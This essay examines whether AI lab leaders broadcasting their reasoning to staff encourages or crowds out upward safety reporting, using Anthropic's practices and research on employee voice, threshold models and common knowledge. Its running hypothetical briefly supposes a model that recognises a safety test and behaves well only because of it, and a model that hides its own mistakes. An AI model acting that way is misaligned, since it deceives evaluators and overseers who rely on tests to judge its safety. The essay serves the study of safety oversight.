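# Does leaders broadcasting their reasoning help or hinder upward safety reporting inside AI labs?

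## What leaders broadcast and what staff need to report

AI labs are companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence models, and they depend on their staff to notice when a model, test or procedure is unsafe. An upward safety report is any message in which staff warn people with more authority that something is or may be unsafe. It can be a remark after a meeting, or it can go through a formal channel such as a hotline, a named officer or an anonymous form. Some lab leaders also broadcast their reasoning, which means they explain it often and candidly to the whole staff in talks, memos or chat posts. Broadcasting might make staff more or less willing to report safety problems and to disagree. No known study measures this effect inside an AI lab, so nearly all the relevant research comes from other workplaces and applies to labs only by inference.

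Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave an unusually full description of the practice in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Every two weeks, Amodei speaks to the whole company for an hour. Using a three- or four-page document, he covers three or four topics, which may include Anthropic's models, its products, the rest of the industry or geopolitics. He tells staff what he and the other leaders are thinking, then answers questions. A large fraction of the company, which had about 2,500 employees at the time, attends in person or remotely. Between talks, he writes in his own Slack channel, often in response to staff questions or to worries raised in internal surveys.

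Amodei said the point was "to get a reputation of telling the company the truth about what's happening". He wants to acknowledge problems and avoid the defensive language companies use in public. He also wants everyone to agree on the mission while they debate how best to accomplish it. He argued that with 2,500 people, a leader can no longer do this person by person, and that a message loses something as it passes down six levels.

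Most of this concerns communication from him to staff. Staff can raise worries with him through the questions and surveys, but he did not present the talks as a way to learn what he does not know. Even if questions took up the entire hour at two minutes each, only thirty of the 2,500 would get a turn. The talk bypasses six levels of management, but an engineer's worry may still have to pass through all six unless she raises it in public.

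Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in the Fortune article *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time*, compared Amodei's style to the "radical transparency" of Ray Dalio, founder of the investment firm Bridgewater Associates, and noted that some critics think such a blunt culture could make employees more closed off. The comparison is only partial, because Dalio encourages employees to give honest feedback to senior people, whereas the candour Amodei described is mainly his own.

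### Four kinds of message

Whether broadcasting helps may depend on what a staff member has to report. In a hypothetical lab, three weeks before a model's release, the chief executive explains in his fortnightly talk that a rival is close behind, that he finds the safety tests reassuring, and that a monitoring program will catch whatever the tests missed. An engineer called Ruth is in the audience.

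The next morning Ruth discovers that the monitoring program has failed to record about one in twenty of the model's actions since a recent update. This is a hidden defect, and nobody above her knows about it. The talk may well encourage her to report it, because it showed her that the release decision relies on the monitor, so her finding matters outside her own team. But it could also discourage her, if she assumes that leaders who talk so fluently about the monitor must already know its faults. If she does report the defect, anyone can check her claim, and its value does not depend on her seniority.

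Of all Ruth's messages, her doubt about a test result looks the most exposed to crowding out, in which staff pass on less of their own knowledge because a leader has stated a view. One of the reassuring tests checked whether the model lies about its own mistakes. Ruth suspects that the model recognised the test and behaved well for that reason, but she cannot prove it. The chief executive has seen the same result, knows more than she does about almost everything else, and has told the entire company what he thinks of it, so she could easily discount her suspicion. If he had said instead that he trusted this test least, the same talk might have prompted her to tell him about her doubt.

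Ruth also knows of a breach of the lab's safety policy. The policy requires a second team to repeat the test, and her manager signed the form although nobody had repeated it. To report this, she has to accuse her manager, so she needs to know what will happen to her afterwards. She would learn little about that from an hour-long talk on rivals and strategy. The mood of the talks might matter more than their content. Amodei told Patel that he wants everyone to have faith that their colleagues are working for the right reason. In a company where people have that faith, Ruth might expect a fair hearing, or she might feel that she was betraying her colleagues.

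Lastly, she thinks the lab should not be racing its rival at all. This is strategic dissent, meaning disagreement with a decision or direction that everyone already knows about. Anthropic's staff had reason for such dissent in the same month as the interview, when the company dropped a pledge not to continue training beyond a certain capability level unless adequate safety measures were guaranteed. When leaders broadcast their reasoning, the dissenter has an argument to respond to and can respond during question time. The leader learns that she disagrees and why, but doesn't learn any hidden facts from her.

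Researchers sort messages somewhat differently. *Employee Voice and Silence* (Morrison, 2022), a review of 158 papers, describes a growing practice of separating suggestions from warnings about problems, because the two have different causes and emotional effects. People who raise problems become more anxious, while people who make suggestions feel pride. Ruth's news about the monitor is plainly a warning. Her views on strategy are closer to a suggestion, though they include criticism. Morrison also identifies a serious gap in the standard questionnaires, which do not ask about raising misconduct or fraud. The research therefore has least to offer on the skipped test, where a lab might most want guidance.

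### Why people keep concerns to themselves

In this literature, voice means choosing to speak up at work with ideas, concerns or disagreement meant to change something. Silence means knowingly withholding a concern or information that others could use, so an employee who has noticed nothing is not silent in this sense.

Some of the reluctance to report bad news has nothing to do with bosses. In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser recruited people to compare deodorants. While they worked, they overheard that a man named Glenn Lester should call home at once because there was very good news for him or, in the other version, very bad news. Lester then walked in. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, nine participants immediately gave him the full message when the news was good, but only two did when it was bad. The rest of those with bad news were more likely to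 tell him to call home without saying whether the news was good or bad. Both groups felt equally responsible for passing the message on. Rosen and Tesser called this the MUM effect, after keeping "mum" about undesirable messages.

People seem to remain reluctant to share bad news even when invited to speak. Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, asked students to imagine that they had glimpsed a close friend's exam mark and that the friend then asked about it. On a seven-point scale, reluctance to share the mark averaged 5.4 when the friend had failed and 2.3 when the friend had passed. Fear of distressing the friend predicted the reluctance far better than fear of taking the blame. A leader who takes questions is somewhat like the friend, since both have invited someone to speak. But the students only imagined the scene, and the friend, unlike a leader, had no say over their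 promotion.

Rank makes things worse. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) cites several older studies in which subordinates played down negative information when they talked to superiors. The evidence is inconsistent, but it suggests that people filter most when they are ambitious and when they distrust their supervisor. A 1986 survey by Janet Fulk and Sirish Mani, also described by The Decision Lab, offers mild support for broadcasting. Among more than 300 employees of a public utility, those who trusted their supervisor and found them supportive were less likely to distort what they passed up, and those whose supervisors communicated frequently tended to communicate frequently in return. But these were immediate supervisors, whom employees could answer in person.

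Milliken and colleagues then interviewed 40 full-time employees recruited through part-time business classes. Thirty-four of them (85 per cent) had at some time felt unable to raise an issue with those above them, although they thought it important. Only about half felt generally comfortable speaking up. Another quarter could speak up only with certain people or on certain subjects, and most of these could discuss a particular task or project but not a wider concern about the organisation. The most common subject that interviewees felt unable to raise was the competence or performance of a colleague or boss, which 37.5 per cent mentioned. Problems with the organisation's processes or performance came next, at 35 per cent. Disagreement with company policies or decisions accounted for 22.5 per cent, and ethics and fairness for 20 per cent. Ruth's news about her manager fits at least two of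 these categories.

The interviewees' reasons were broadly of two kinds, fear and futility. Among the fears, 30 per cent did not want others to see them as a troublemaker or complainer, 27.5 per cent worried about damaging a relationship, and 22.5 per cent expected retaliation, such as losing a job or a promotion. Futility, the belief that speaking up will change nothing, was mentioned by 25 per cent, and "Why bother" was a typical phrase. Retaliation ranked below labels and relationships, and a chief executive who promises that nobody will lose their job for raising a concern still cannot guarantee that their colleagues will go on liking them.

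The sample was small and young, and the interviewees relied on memory, so the percentages are rough at best. Still, 26 of the 34 who had kept quiet indicated that colleagues knew about the same issue and felt just as uneasy about raising it.

Morrison and Milliken (2000) had already addressed this collective side in *Organizational silence*, their term for employees' widespread withholding of information about potential problems. In a shorter version of the argument, *Sounds of Silence*, they trace it to managers' fear of negative feedback and to three beliefs that managers tend to hold without stating them: that employees are self-interested and untrustworthy, that top management knows best, and that agreement is a sign of health while dissent should be avoided. Managers who think this way ask for little feedback and dismiss what they get. Employees compare notes and conclude that speaking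 up is dangerous or pointless, often on thin, second-hand evidence. If one critic misses a promotion, for example, word may spread that the company punishes critics. The managers then take the silence for consensus.

This theoretical model only partly fits a leader who broadcasts his reasoning. Someone who explains himself to the whole staff every fortnight hardly treats them as untrustworthy, and Amodei said that Anthropic tries to hire people it trusts. The belief in agreement is harder to rule out. Amodei lists having everyone "on the same page about the mission" among the benefits of his approach, though he also lists debate about the means. Regular talks may also make a leader more likely to mistake silence at question time for agreement, when staff may only have learned what he thinks.

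### Safety, and who creates it

Psychological safety is the belief that one will not be punished or humiliated for raising a problem, a question or a mistake. *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) treats it as a belief that members of a team share. In a study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, Edmondson found that teams with more psychological safety showed more learning behaviour, which went with better performance. Psychological safety has little to do with closeness, and in a passage that appears in Boston University's *Psychological Safety*, Edmondson warns that a cohesive group can be less willing to disagree and to challenge others' views. This matters for broadcasting because a stirring talk about a common mission is a good way to produce cohesion, which a leader could mistake for safety.

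A related term is voice climate, a group's shared belief about whether speaking up is safe and whether it does any good. *Speaking Up in Groups* (Morrison, Wheeler-Smith and Kamdar, 2011) measured it in 42 groups of engineers in one division of a large chemical company in India. The groups' scores ranged from 2.86 to 5.79 on a seven-point scale, even though all of them presumably got the same cues from top management. A group's climate predicted how much each engineer spoke up, as rated by the group leader, even after accounting for the engineer's own satisfaction and attachment to the group. Each extra point of attachment went with a voice rating 1.21 points higher in groups with a favourable climate, but only 0.33 points higher in groups with a poor one.

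If labs are similar, a chief executive's talk reaches dozens of teams, each with its own climate for speaking up, and is understood differently in each. It might deepen Ruth's commitment to the company, yet she might still not report a problem because of what happened the last time somebody on her team raised one. The study by Morrison and colleagues is limited because it took all its measurements at one time, so speaking up may have shaped climate as well as the reverse, and because its questions dealt mostly with recommendations and new ideas. *Speaking up to higher-ups* (Detert and Treviño, 2010), which drew on 89 interviews at a high-technology multinational, concluded that leaders at many levels, senior managers as well as supervisors, influence what employees believe about speaking up, both directly and indirectly.

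### Plenty of argument, and a missing report

A workplace with a lot of voice can also have a lot of silence. *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021), a meta-analysis that statistically pooled earlier studies, found a correlation between the two of only −0.15, which when squared means they share about 2 per cent of their variation. On any single issue voice and silence are opposites, since Ruth either mentions the monitor or keeps it to herself. But people at work face many issues, and a person can speak up about several while staying silent about several others.

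Voice and silence also have different causes. Across 162 papers, Sherf and colleagues compared how well each was predicted by psychological safety and by perceived impact, the belief that speaking up is likely to change something (roughly the opposite of futility). Perceived impact accounted for 67 per cent of the variation in voice that their model could predict, and psychological safety for 28 per cent. For silence, psychological safety accounted for 85 per cent of the predictable variation and perceived impact for 11 per cent. In both cases, the predictable variation was much less than the total. They attribute the difference to separate motivational systems, one for pursuing what one wants, which governs voice, and one for avoiding harm to oneself, which governs silence.

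A second study, which followed employees for six months, found the same pattern. It found no sign that voice or silence changed people's later sense of impact or safety, so the beliefs probably do influence the behaviour rather than the reverse. The evidence on silence is thinner, with about 12,500 respondents in the meta-analysis against more than 50,000 for voice. Morrison's earlier review, also called *Employee Voice and Silence* (2014), notes that psychological safety is more closely linked to warnings about problems than to suggestions. Safety should therefore matter doubly to whether Ruth reports her news about the monitor, while whether she shares her views on strategy should depend more on whether she thinks anyone will act on them.

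Broadcasting seems more likely to convince staff that speaking up has an effect than that it is safe. A leader who gives his reasons, takes questions and later reports what he changed gives staff reason to think their arguments matter. UNC Executive Development's *Employees Have a Voice* similarly recommends that managers who want employees to speak up more invite ideas and then explain what became of them. Its advice on silence is different: managers should protect people who raise sensitive subjects from backlash, and may need to ask about those subjects in a different setting. A company-wide meeting is an especially bad setting for accusing one's manager.

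Staff can therefore argue openly with leaders and still not report a safety problem. Ruth might publicly challenge the chief executive on strategy without ever mentioning the monitor or the skipped test. Anyone who judged the lab by its question time would think that staff speak up. Fear need not be the reason for her silence. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Strategic Silence Helps Employees* reports that Michael Parke, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, has since found that some of the highest performers deliberately withhold concerns until the time is right, and that managers often reward them for it. If Ruth does the same with a release three weeks away, she may report the problem too late.

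There are three positions on how broadcasting affects someone like Ruth. The first is that candour encourages her to raise concerns, because a leader who shares his reasons and doubts shows staff what matters and makes it normal to talk about problems. The second is that it discourages her, because people who know what the leader thinks will trust their own evidence less or trim it to fit his view. The third is that the talks make little difference, and that reporting depends on whether Ruth has a safe place to take her report and what happened to the last person who made one.

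## The case that candid leaders draw concerns out

Amodei told Patel that he objects to passing messages through six levels of management. His objection applies at least as well to concerns raised by staff as to news from leaders. If each of six managers passed on nine in ten of the concerns they heard, only about half would reach the chief executive.

Amodei also has reason to want to hear those worries. When Patel asked what future historians of AI would find hardest to see, Amodei said he feared that some critical decision would come down to someone walking into his office with half a page of notes and giving him two minutes to choose between two options. Employees who have listened to his reasoning for a year should have a better idea of what to put in those notes and when to tell him he chose wrongly.

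Anthropic has kept the habit as it has grown. It had 3,500 employees by October 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO*. A month later, The Washington Post described Amodei as still leading in the same way, according to Slashdot's summary, *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026).

### Arguing with Dario

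Amol Avasare, Anthropic's head of growth, described the same culture in an April 2026 podcast interview with Lenny's Newsletter, *Head of Growth (Anthropic): "Claude is growing itself at this point"*. He said every employee has a Slack channel, called a notebook, where they post their thoughts much as they would on Twitter, and colleagues from other teams can follow along. After one all-hands meeting, an employee who disliked how Amodei had put something told him so in his notebook, which set off a big debate. Avasare said the company encourages people to "argue with Dario", and that challenging leaders in public creates trust.

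Notebooks let employees raise objections that the talks leave too little time for. The objections also stay visible, so colleagues can see how Amodei answers them and what happens to the people who made them. In Morrison and Milliken's account of silence, employees decided from second-hand stories that speaking up was dangerous. Anthropic's employees can see for themselves how a critic is treated. If she is still on good terms with the chief executive a month later, that is better evidence that speaking up is safe than a promise would be.

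The employee in Avasare's anecdote disagreed with a remark that the whole company had heard. This differs from a safety report because the employee did not have to disclose a fault or accuse a manager. For candour to help with safety, it must also bring out facts that leaders do not have.

### How a leader's words could bring out a report

A leader who names a problem can make it easier for staff to mention. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in a 2025 book that blunt statements, unlike euphemisms, create common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows that everyone else has understood. Suppose the chief executive of Ruth's lab had written that its evaluation methods "continue to mature". Half the staff might take this to mean that the test for lying is unreliable, but none of them could be sure the others had read it that way, and whoever said so aloud would be the first. If he writes instead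 that he doesn't trust the test, Ruth can join the discussion he began by giving her own reasons for doubting it. Amodei's wish to "call things what they are" could have this effect if the things he names include weaknesses in his own lab's safety work.

Leaders who explain their reasoning also give staff something to check. An engineer who looks after the lab's data storage might know that it sometimes drops a few records and consider this a minor nuisance. If she then heard the chief executive explain that a release is safe because the monitoring program keeps a complete record of what the model does, she would realise that the dropped records undermine his argument. Before the talk, she would not have reported the problem however safe she felt speaking up, because she did not know that she had anything to report.

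This is probably the best argument for broadcasting. The notebooks strengthen it because staff can read researchers' reasoning as well as the chief executive's. But the argument holds only if leaders give reasons specific enough to be proved wrong. An hour-long talk about competing with rivals and the importance of the mission contains little that an engineer in data storage could refute.

A leader who states a commitment in public gives staff a standard to hold him to. Avasare said he had recently posted in his notebook about being comfortable leaving money on the table, and he explained elsewhere in the interview that his team gives up growth for safety, the brand and product quality. New engineers on his team saw the post and, he said, learned that Anthropic differs from their previous employers. If one of them later thinks an experiment compromises safety, she can quote the post to him.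 Because she is asking her boss to follow his own rule, it is harder to dismiss her as a troublemaker, the label that worried so many of the employees Milliken and colleagues interviewed. But this protection lasts only as long as the rule does, and leaders can change their rules, as Anthropic did when it dropped its training pledge in February 2026.

### Knowing that everyone heard

People who hear a public statement also learn something about one another. In *Rational Ritual*, Chwe (2001) explains this with a story about two colleagues riding home on a packed bus. A friend on the pavement calls out to invite them both for a drink. Each would happily get off, but only if the other does. One of them hears the invitation but can't see whether his colleague heard it, so he stays on. Even if he sees his colleague look up, he may stay on because he can't tell whether she knows that he heard it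 too.

Chwe calls this a coordination problem, in which each person wants to act only if others do too. To solve it, people need common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If the chief executive emailed each employee privately, Ruth would get the message but wouldn't know who else had. If he said the same thing in front of the company, she would know that her colleagues had heard it and that they knew she had too.

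*Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) found that people take a short cut instead of thinking through an endless chain of "she knows that he knows". They seem to treat an openly witnessed event as something that everybody knows everybody knows. Participants read about events such as a car crash and rated how confident they were in what two characters believed. When the characters had witnessed the event together, average confidence was 87.7 per cent that they knew about it and 72.5 per cent for beliefs about beliefs six layers deep. Confidence was far lower when one character had learned of the event without the other's knowledge.

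People also act on common knowledge. In an experiment reported in *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, participants could work alone for a guaranteed profit or try to work with a partner for a larger one, which they would get only if the partner made the same choice. More of them took the risk when a loudspeaker had announced the payoffs than when a messenger had told both partners or each had learned them privately. Chwe describes a similar result outside the laboratory in the 2015 article *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge*. Eric Arias tested an audio soap opera against violence towards women in a village in Oaxaca, Mexico. Villagers who listened to it at home on a CD player did not change their attitudes significantly, but it had an effect when it was played over the village loudspeaker or at community meetings.

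None of these audiences had a boss to fear, and the soap opera changed attitudes, which are easier to change than whether someone reports their manager. Chwe himself also notes that public ceremonies help keep existing authorities in place, because people are more likely to support an authority when they know that others do. If the chief executive tells a full hall that the monitoring program is sound, Ruth knows that everyone else heard it and will see any doubt she expresses as contradicting him.

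Avasare also describes the notebooks as serving two purposes. He values them for openness, but he told Lenny's Newsletter that they also let leaders "scale your beliefs and views" across a growing organisation and avoid drift. A culture could be open and still spread its leaders' views. Whether staff report concerns depends on whether those views include admitting faults.

### Ten engineers who know about a fault

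In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how much a group's behavior can depend on one person. A person's threshold is the number of others who must do something before she will do it too, the point at which the benefits to her begin to outweigh the drawbacks. Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, and soon all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 takes the place of the person with a threshold of 1, the first window still breaks, but nobody joins in. The two crowds differ by only one person's threshold, yet a newspaper would describe the first as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker.

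Suppose ten engineers know about a fault in the monitoring program, and their thresholds for speaking up are 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Each would speak if enough of the others already had. But nobody has a threshold of 0, so nobody starts, and the leader hears nothing.

Then the chief executive admits in his fortnightly talk that the program has a fault. If the engineers count him as one person speaking up, that is enough to get all ten to speak up.

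| Voices heard so far, including the leader's | Thresholds of the engineers who speak next | Engineers who have now spoken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 and 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 and 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 and 7 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 and 9 | 10 |

Granovetter wrote the general rule as r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the share of the group that has acted by time t and F[r(t)] is the share whose thresholds are no higher than r(t). The process stops when another round adds nobody. Among the engineers, nobody acts without the leader's admission, and ten act with it.

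Small changes in the thresholds can change this result. If the two most willing engineers had thresholds of 2, nobody would follow the leader in speaking up, although the average threshold would have risen only from 4.6 to 4.8. The first person to speak also doesn't have to be the leader. If one of those two engineers had a threshold of 0 and the other's stayed the same, she would speak up first and the other nine would follow, even if the leader said nothing.

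A leader might count for more than one voice. In the model of revolution that the economist Timur Kuran developed in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), people carry different weights according to their influence, so a lieutenant in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region. A chief executive who counted as two voices could get even the more reluctant group of engineers to start raising concerns.

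Kuran mainly studied why people express public preferences that differ from their private ones. He called this preference falsification in his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (quoted in Econlib's *The prevalence of preference falsification*). In his 1989 model, a person who privately prefers x and publicly supports y gets a total benefit of R(y) + N(y | x). R is the benefit to reputation, which grows with the number of people who publicly take the same side. N is the benefit of integrity, which shrinks as the public position moves away from the private one. An engineer who thinks a fault could kill people would therefore lose more by staying silent than a colleague who thinks it trivial, and would need fewer others to speak before she did.

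While everyone waits, leaders can badly misjudge the situation. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fell, a CIA study found his position very secure. Kuran's later article on the revolutions of 1989, *Now out of Never*, describes how East Europeans hid their dislike of their governments and so misled everyone, including themselves, about how likely an uprising was to succeed. A lab leader who hears no complaints about the monitoring program could likewise fail to realize that ten engineers are worried about it.

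He could also make it worse. Suppose he tells the company that his team has dealt with the fault when it hasn't. Speaking up now means contradicting him, so each engineer wants one more person to go first, and the thresholds become 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. Before the talk, one outspoken colleague from another team would have been enough to get all ten to speak up, but now one colleague isn't enough to get any of them to. The leader has spoken as often as before and in as open a manner, and he may sincerely believe what he said. The threshold model therefore supports admitting faults, but not broadcasting in general, and it counts against premature reassurance.

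It also fits some kinds of message much better than others. A leader cannot admit a fault he has not heard of, so if engineers report a fault only after he admits it, he will hear ten accounts of something he already knew. He would learn more by admitting a general weakness, for example that the lab's monitoring has gaps, and letting engineers fill in the particulars. If anyone can check a fault, one report is enough, and each engineer may even leave it to somebody else to make. Kuran assumes that a person's own choice has a negligible effect on the outcome. That is reasonable for one employee's view on whether to race a rival, but not for Ruth's discovery that the monitor misses one action in twenty.

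The number of people who share her concern matters more when she doubts the test, because she can't prove the doubt but it would be hard to ignore if ten people had it. It also matters when she has to accuse her manager, though something other than a talk might work better there. Chwe describes Callisto, a system for reporting sexual assault that automatically sends a survivor's evidence to the authorities once another person uploads evidence about the same perpetrator. With a similar system, two engineers who both know that a manager signs for tests nobody has run could find each other without either having to go first, and without the chief executive saying anything.

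### Who argues, and who describes the arguing

The people who argue with Amodei in his notebook may not be the people with the most to lose. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for striking than teachers with it, because a small group of strikers is in more danger when its members are easy to dismiss. Similarly, contradicting the chief executive is much riskier for a new engineer whose visa depends on her job than for a well-known researcher with offers from three other labs. Employees also have more at stake than they used to. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a public company worth $1 trillion, and an employee with shares in it could lose a lot by being pushed out, or by correctly reporting a fault that delays a release.

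Defenders of candour can fairly reply that secure employees are supposed to speak first. Their example encourages people who are slightly more reluctant, and so on down to the new engineer. That works when everybody knows about the problem. If only the new engineer knows, her senior colleagues' example helps her much less, because they can show her that the chief executive tolerates argument but can't report a problem they don't know about.

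A harder problem is that the favourable accounts come from executives. Amodei was describing his own work. Avasare called the culture Anthropic's "secret sauce" and said he had not met a single colleague who had checked out, which is hard to take at face value in a company of thousands. In his favour, he said he joined somewhat sceptical, knowing nobody there, and found the company more serious about its mission than he had expected. The press has since repeated his story about the notebooks, but the version in Digital Today relays a Business Insider article that draws on the same interview, so it is not a separate account.

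Less contented staff may be unable to answer. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls seven months as a junior employee in 2022 and 2023, and mentions the confidentiality agreements he signed and how little the public knows about life inside the labs. He acknowledges that his account is selective too. He chose emotionally intense moments, partly because he remembers them best and partly because sharing them does not go against the spirit of those agreements. The outside commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judges the company's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. Better evidence would come from employees who spoke without being asked by an interviewer, as some did when they replied publicly to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026.

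### What would count against it

If candour draws concerns out, staff should send more reports about a weakness after a leader publicly names it. Some of those reports should come from junior employees, and the reports should contain facts the leader did not mention. If staff argue more in the notebooks but the number of safety reports stays flat, candour is encouraging little besides strategic dissent. Experiments on leaders who admit their own faults bear on part of this prediction, but not on whether the reports contain anything new.

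The argument from common knowledge is riskier because it implies that admitting something in front of everyone should produce more reports than privately sending each employee the same admission. If the two work equally well, a meeting is unnecessary. The threshold model also implies that reports about widely known problems should come in bursts soon after somebody visibly speaks up, and should fall off after a leader announces that a problem is under control, even when it isn't.

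A lab could test most of this with its own records by starting from faults that an audit or accident later revealed. This would be more reliable than counting reports, since staff also report more when more goes wrong. For each fault, investigators could ask who had known about it beforehand, whether any of them had told someone with the authority to act, and what the leader had last told the company about the subject. If people who had just heard the leader admit to weaknesses in that area were no more likely to have spoken up than people who had heard that all was well, that would seriously weaken the case for candour.

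## The case that a leader's reasoning crowds out what staff know

Hearing a leader's reasoning can crowd out what staff know in several ways. They might shade their reports towards the leader's view, trust his account more than their own evidence, assume he has already heard the bad news, or keep quiet to avoid disrupting a shared mission. The cause matters because a promise not to punish anyone would help with shaded reports, but would do almost nothing if staff trust the leader's account over their own evidence or assume he already knows.

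Economists have modeled the first two in detail, but their models are about pay, prices and investment, so applying them to safety reports is an inference.

### Judged by agreement with the boss

Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) showed how a sensible firm can end up rewarding employees for agreeing with their supervisors, even if no supervisor enjoys flattery. The firm wants its employees to work hard at finding things out, but it can judge their work only by a supervisor's opinion. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* restates the basic model with a boss who needs to estimate a number, such as the best setting for part of a design. His employee can produce a better estimate than he can if she works at it. If nobody will ever learn the true number, he can only check her answer against his own rougher estimate, so he rewards her for coming close to it.

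This works well as long as she doesn't know his estimate. Both estimates tend to fall near the truth, so she can best match his by finding the truth and reporting it. Once she has some idea of what he thinks, she can get closer by shifting her report towards his view.

Some invented numbers show how far Ruth would move. She and her boss each estimate how often the lab's new model hides its own mistakes. Her error has a variance (average squared error) of 1, and his has a variance of 3. She also has an impression, vague or exact, of his estimate. If all these errors are independent, the weight she should give her own evidence depends on her goal.

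| Error variance in Ruth's impression of his view | Weight on her own evidence if she wants to be right | Weight on her own evidence if she wants to match him |
|---|---|---|
| No impression at all | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0 (she knows it exactly) | 0.75 | 0.00 |

In the last row, if Ruth wants to match her boss, she repeats his estimate back to him. He learns nothing from her report, and she has no reason to do any work before writing it. Frequent, candid talks from a leader move staff down the table, and more candid talks move them further.

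A chief executive with thousands of employees doesn't review Ruth's work himself. Her manager does, but he has heard the same talk. If he isn't sure how often the model hides its mistakes, he may judge her answer by how closely it matches the chief executive's. Broadcasting could lead every manager in the company to do the same.

The theoretical model best fits Ruth's doubt about the test, because people may not find out before the release whether the AI recognised the test. It hardly fits the fault in the monitoring program, because her manager can check the logs for that.

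Firms can reduce employees' incentive to tell managers what they want to hear. Prendergast found that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay so that its employees stay honest. In *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, Ewerhart and Schmitz replied that a well-designed contract can make an employee both work hard and tell the truth. Labs are unlikely to design their performance reviews that carefully. Some employees may also have a reason to disagree. According to Kim and Ryu, in *Yes-Men and No-Men*, a person may defy an instruction to appear capable. At a company that invites staff to argue with the chief executive, employees could benefit from a reputation for independence. The chief executive would then hear many objections, but employees would raise some of them to impress him.

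### Leaning on what everyone has heard

Ruth might defer to the chief executive without giving her pay a thought. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, modelled a large group of people who each want to act in line with the facts and also in line with one another. Everyone sees the same public signal, such as an official forecast, and each person also has a private signal that nobody else sees. Both contain errors. The precision of a signal is one divided by the variance of its error, and Morris and Shin write α for public precision and β for private precision. A third number, r, between 0 and 1, is the weight each person puts on matching the others. The weight that each person then gives to her private information is:

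β(1 − r) / (α + β(1 − r))

In a lab, r might stand for how much Ruth minds being out of step, either because her team's plans have to fit with other teams' or because she doesn't want to be the only one worried.

| Weight on matching others (r) | Weight on private information if α = 1 and β = 1 | Weight on private information if α = 4 and β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
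| 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

Suppose the chief executive has told the company that the model hides its mistakes 2 per cent of the time, while Ruth's own evidence points to 14 per cent. If the two sources are equally precise and she cares only about the truth, she will settle on 8 per cent. If r, the weight she puts on matching her colleagues, is 0.8, she will settle on 4 per cent. If she also considers his information four times as precise as hers, she will settle on about 2.6 per cent, which is so close to his figure that it hardly seems worth reporting.

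She is acting rationally and isn't frightened. When her own evidence and the chief executive's statement are equally precise, her evidence makes up half of her best guess about the truth. It makes up only a quarter of her best guess about what her colleagues think on average, because they too have given half their weight to the statement, and an eighth of her guess about what they think others think. The more she cares about matching others, the more these guesses about them count, and all of them lean towards the statement everybody heard.

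This is especially bad for a leader who wants to combine what many people know. Morris and Shin consider someone who cares only about how close the group's average comes to the truth. With ten engineers and α and β both equal to 1, such a leader would want each engineer to give 0.91 of the weight to her own evidence, because their separate mistakes tend to cancel out in the average, while a mistake of his that all ten repeat does not. At that weight, the average would have an expected squared error of 0.09. The error would be 0.28 at 0.50, the sensible weight for an engineer who only wants her own answer to be right, and 0.70 at 0.17, not much better than the 1.00 he would get from the public signal alone. The calculation assumes that the engineers' mistakes are unrelated, so it overstates the value of their combined evidence if they all read the same test report.

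Hearing a leader's reasoning may also lead staff to stop examining the evidence themselves. *Central Bank Transparency and the Signal Value of Prices* (Morris and Shin, 2005) uses John Maynard Keynes's example of a newspaper competition in which readers win by picking the faces that most other readers will pick. If a widely watched authority announces his favourites, studying the photographs becomes a waste of time. An engineer who has heard from a leader that a safety test is reassuring may likewise never examine it. She would then have nothing to withhold, so a survey about fear of speaking up would not detect the problem.

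### What a central bank stops hearing

A leader would have to know exactly how heavily staff relied on his opinion to subtract its influence from what they told him. The 2005 paper uses central banks to show why this works badly in practice. Central banks need market prices to tell how the economy is doing, but traders use the banks' own published forecasts in setting those prices. The more a bank shapes what traders believe, the more it sees "merely its own reflection" in prices.

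In the model, economic conditions drift at random each period. The bank observes the average of people's actions in the previous period, plus some noise. If the bank has said nothing, that average reflects only what people know privately. If it has published its estimate, people give their private information less weight, so the average contains less of it but just as much noise. The precision of the bank's new information is multiplied by the square of that weight. At a weight of one half, the information is a quarter as precise as it would have been had the bank said nothing, and at one sixth, it is one thirty-sixth as precise.

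The bank loses information even when r is 0, meaning nobody cares about matching anyone else. It loses more as it becomes better informed, because people then have better reason to rely on it. If that holds in a lab, crowding out would be worst under a leader who is usually right.

Morris and Shin call their argument about real central banks conjectural. They note that the Bank of England sharply revised down its figures for growth in early 2005, putting the outcome at the far edge of the range it had forecast a few months before. Poor information is one of many possible explanations.

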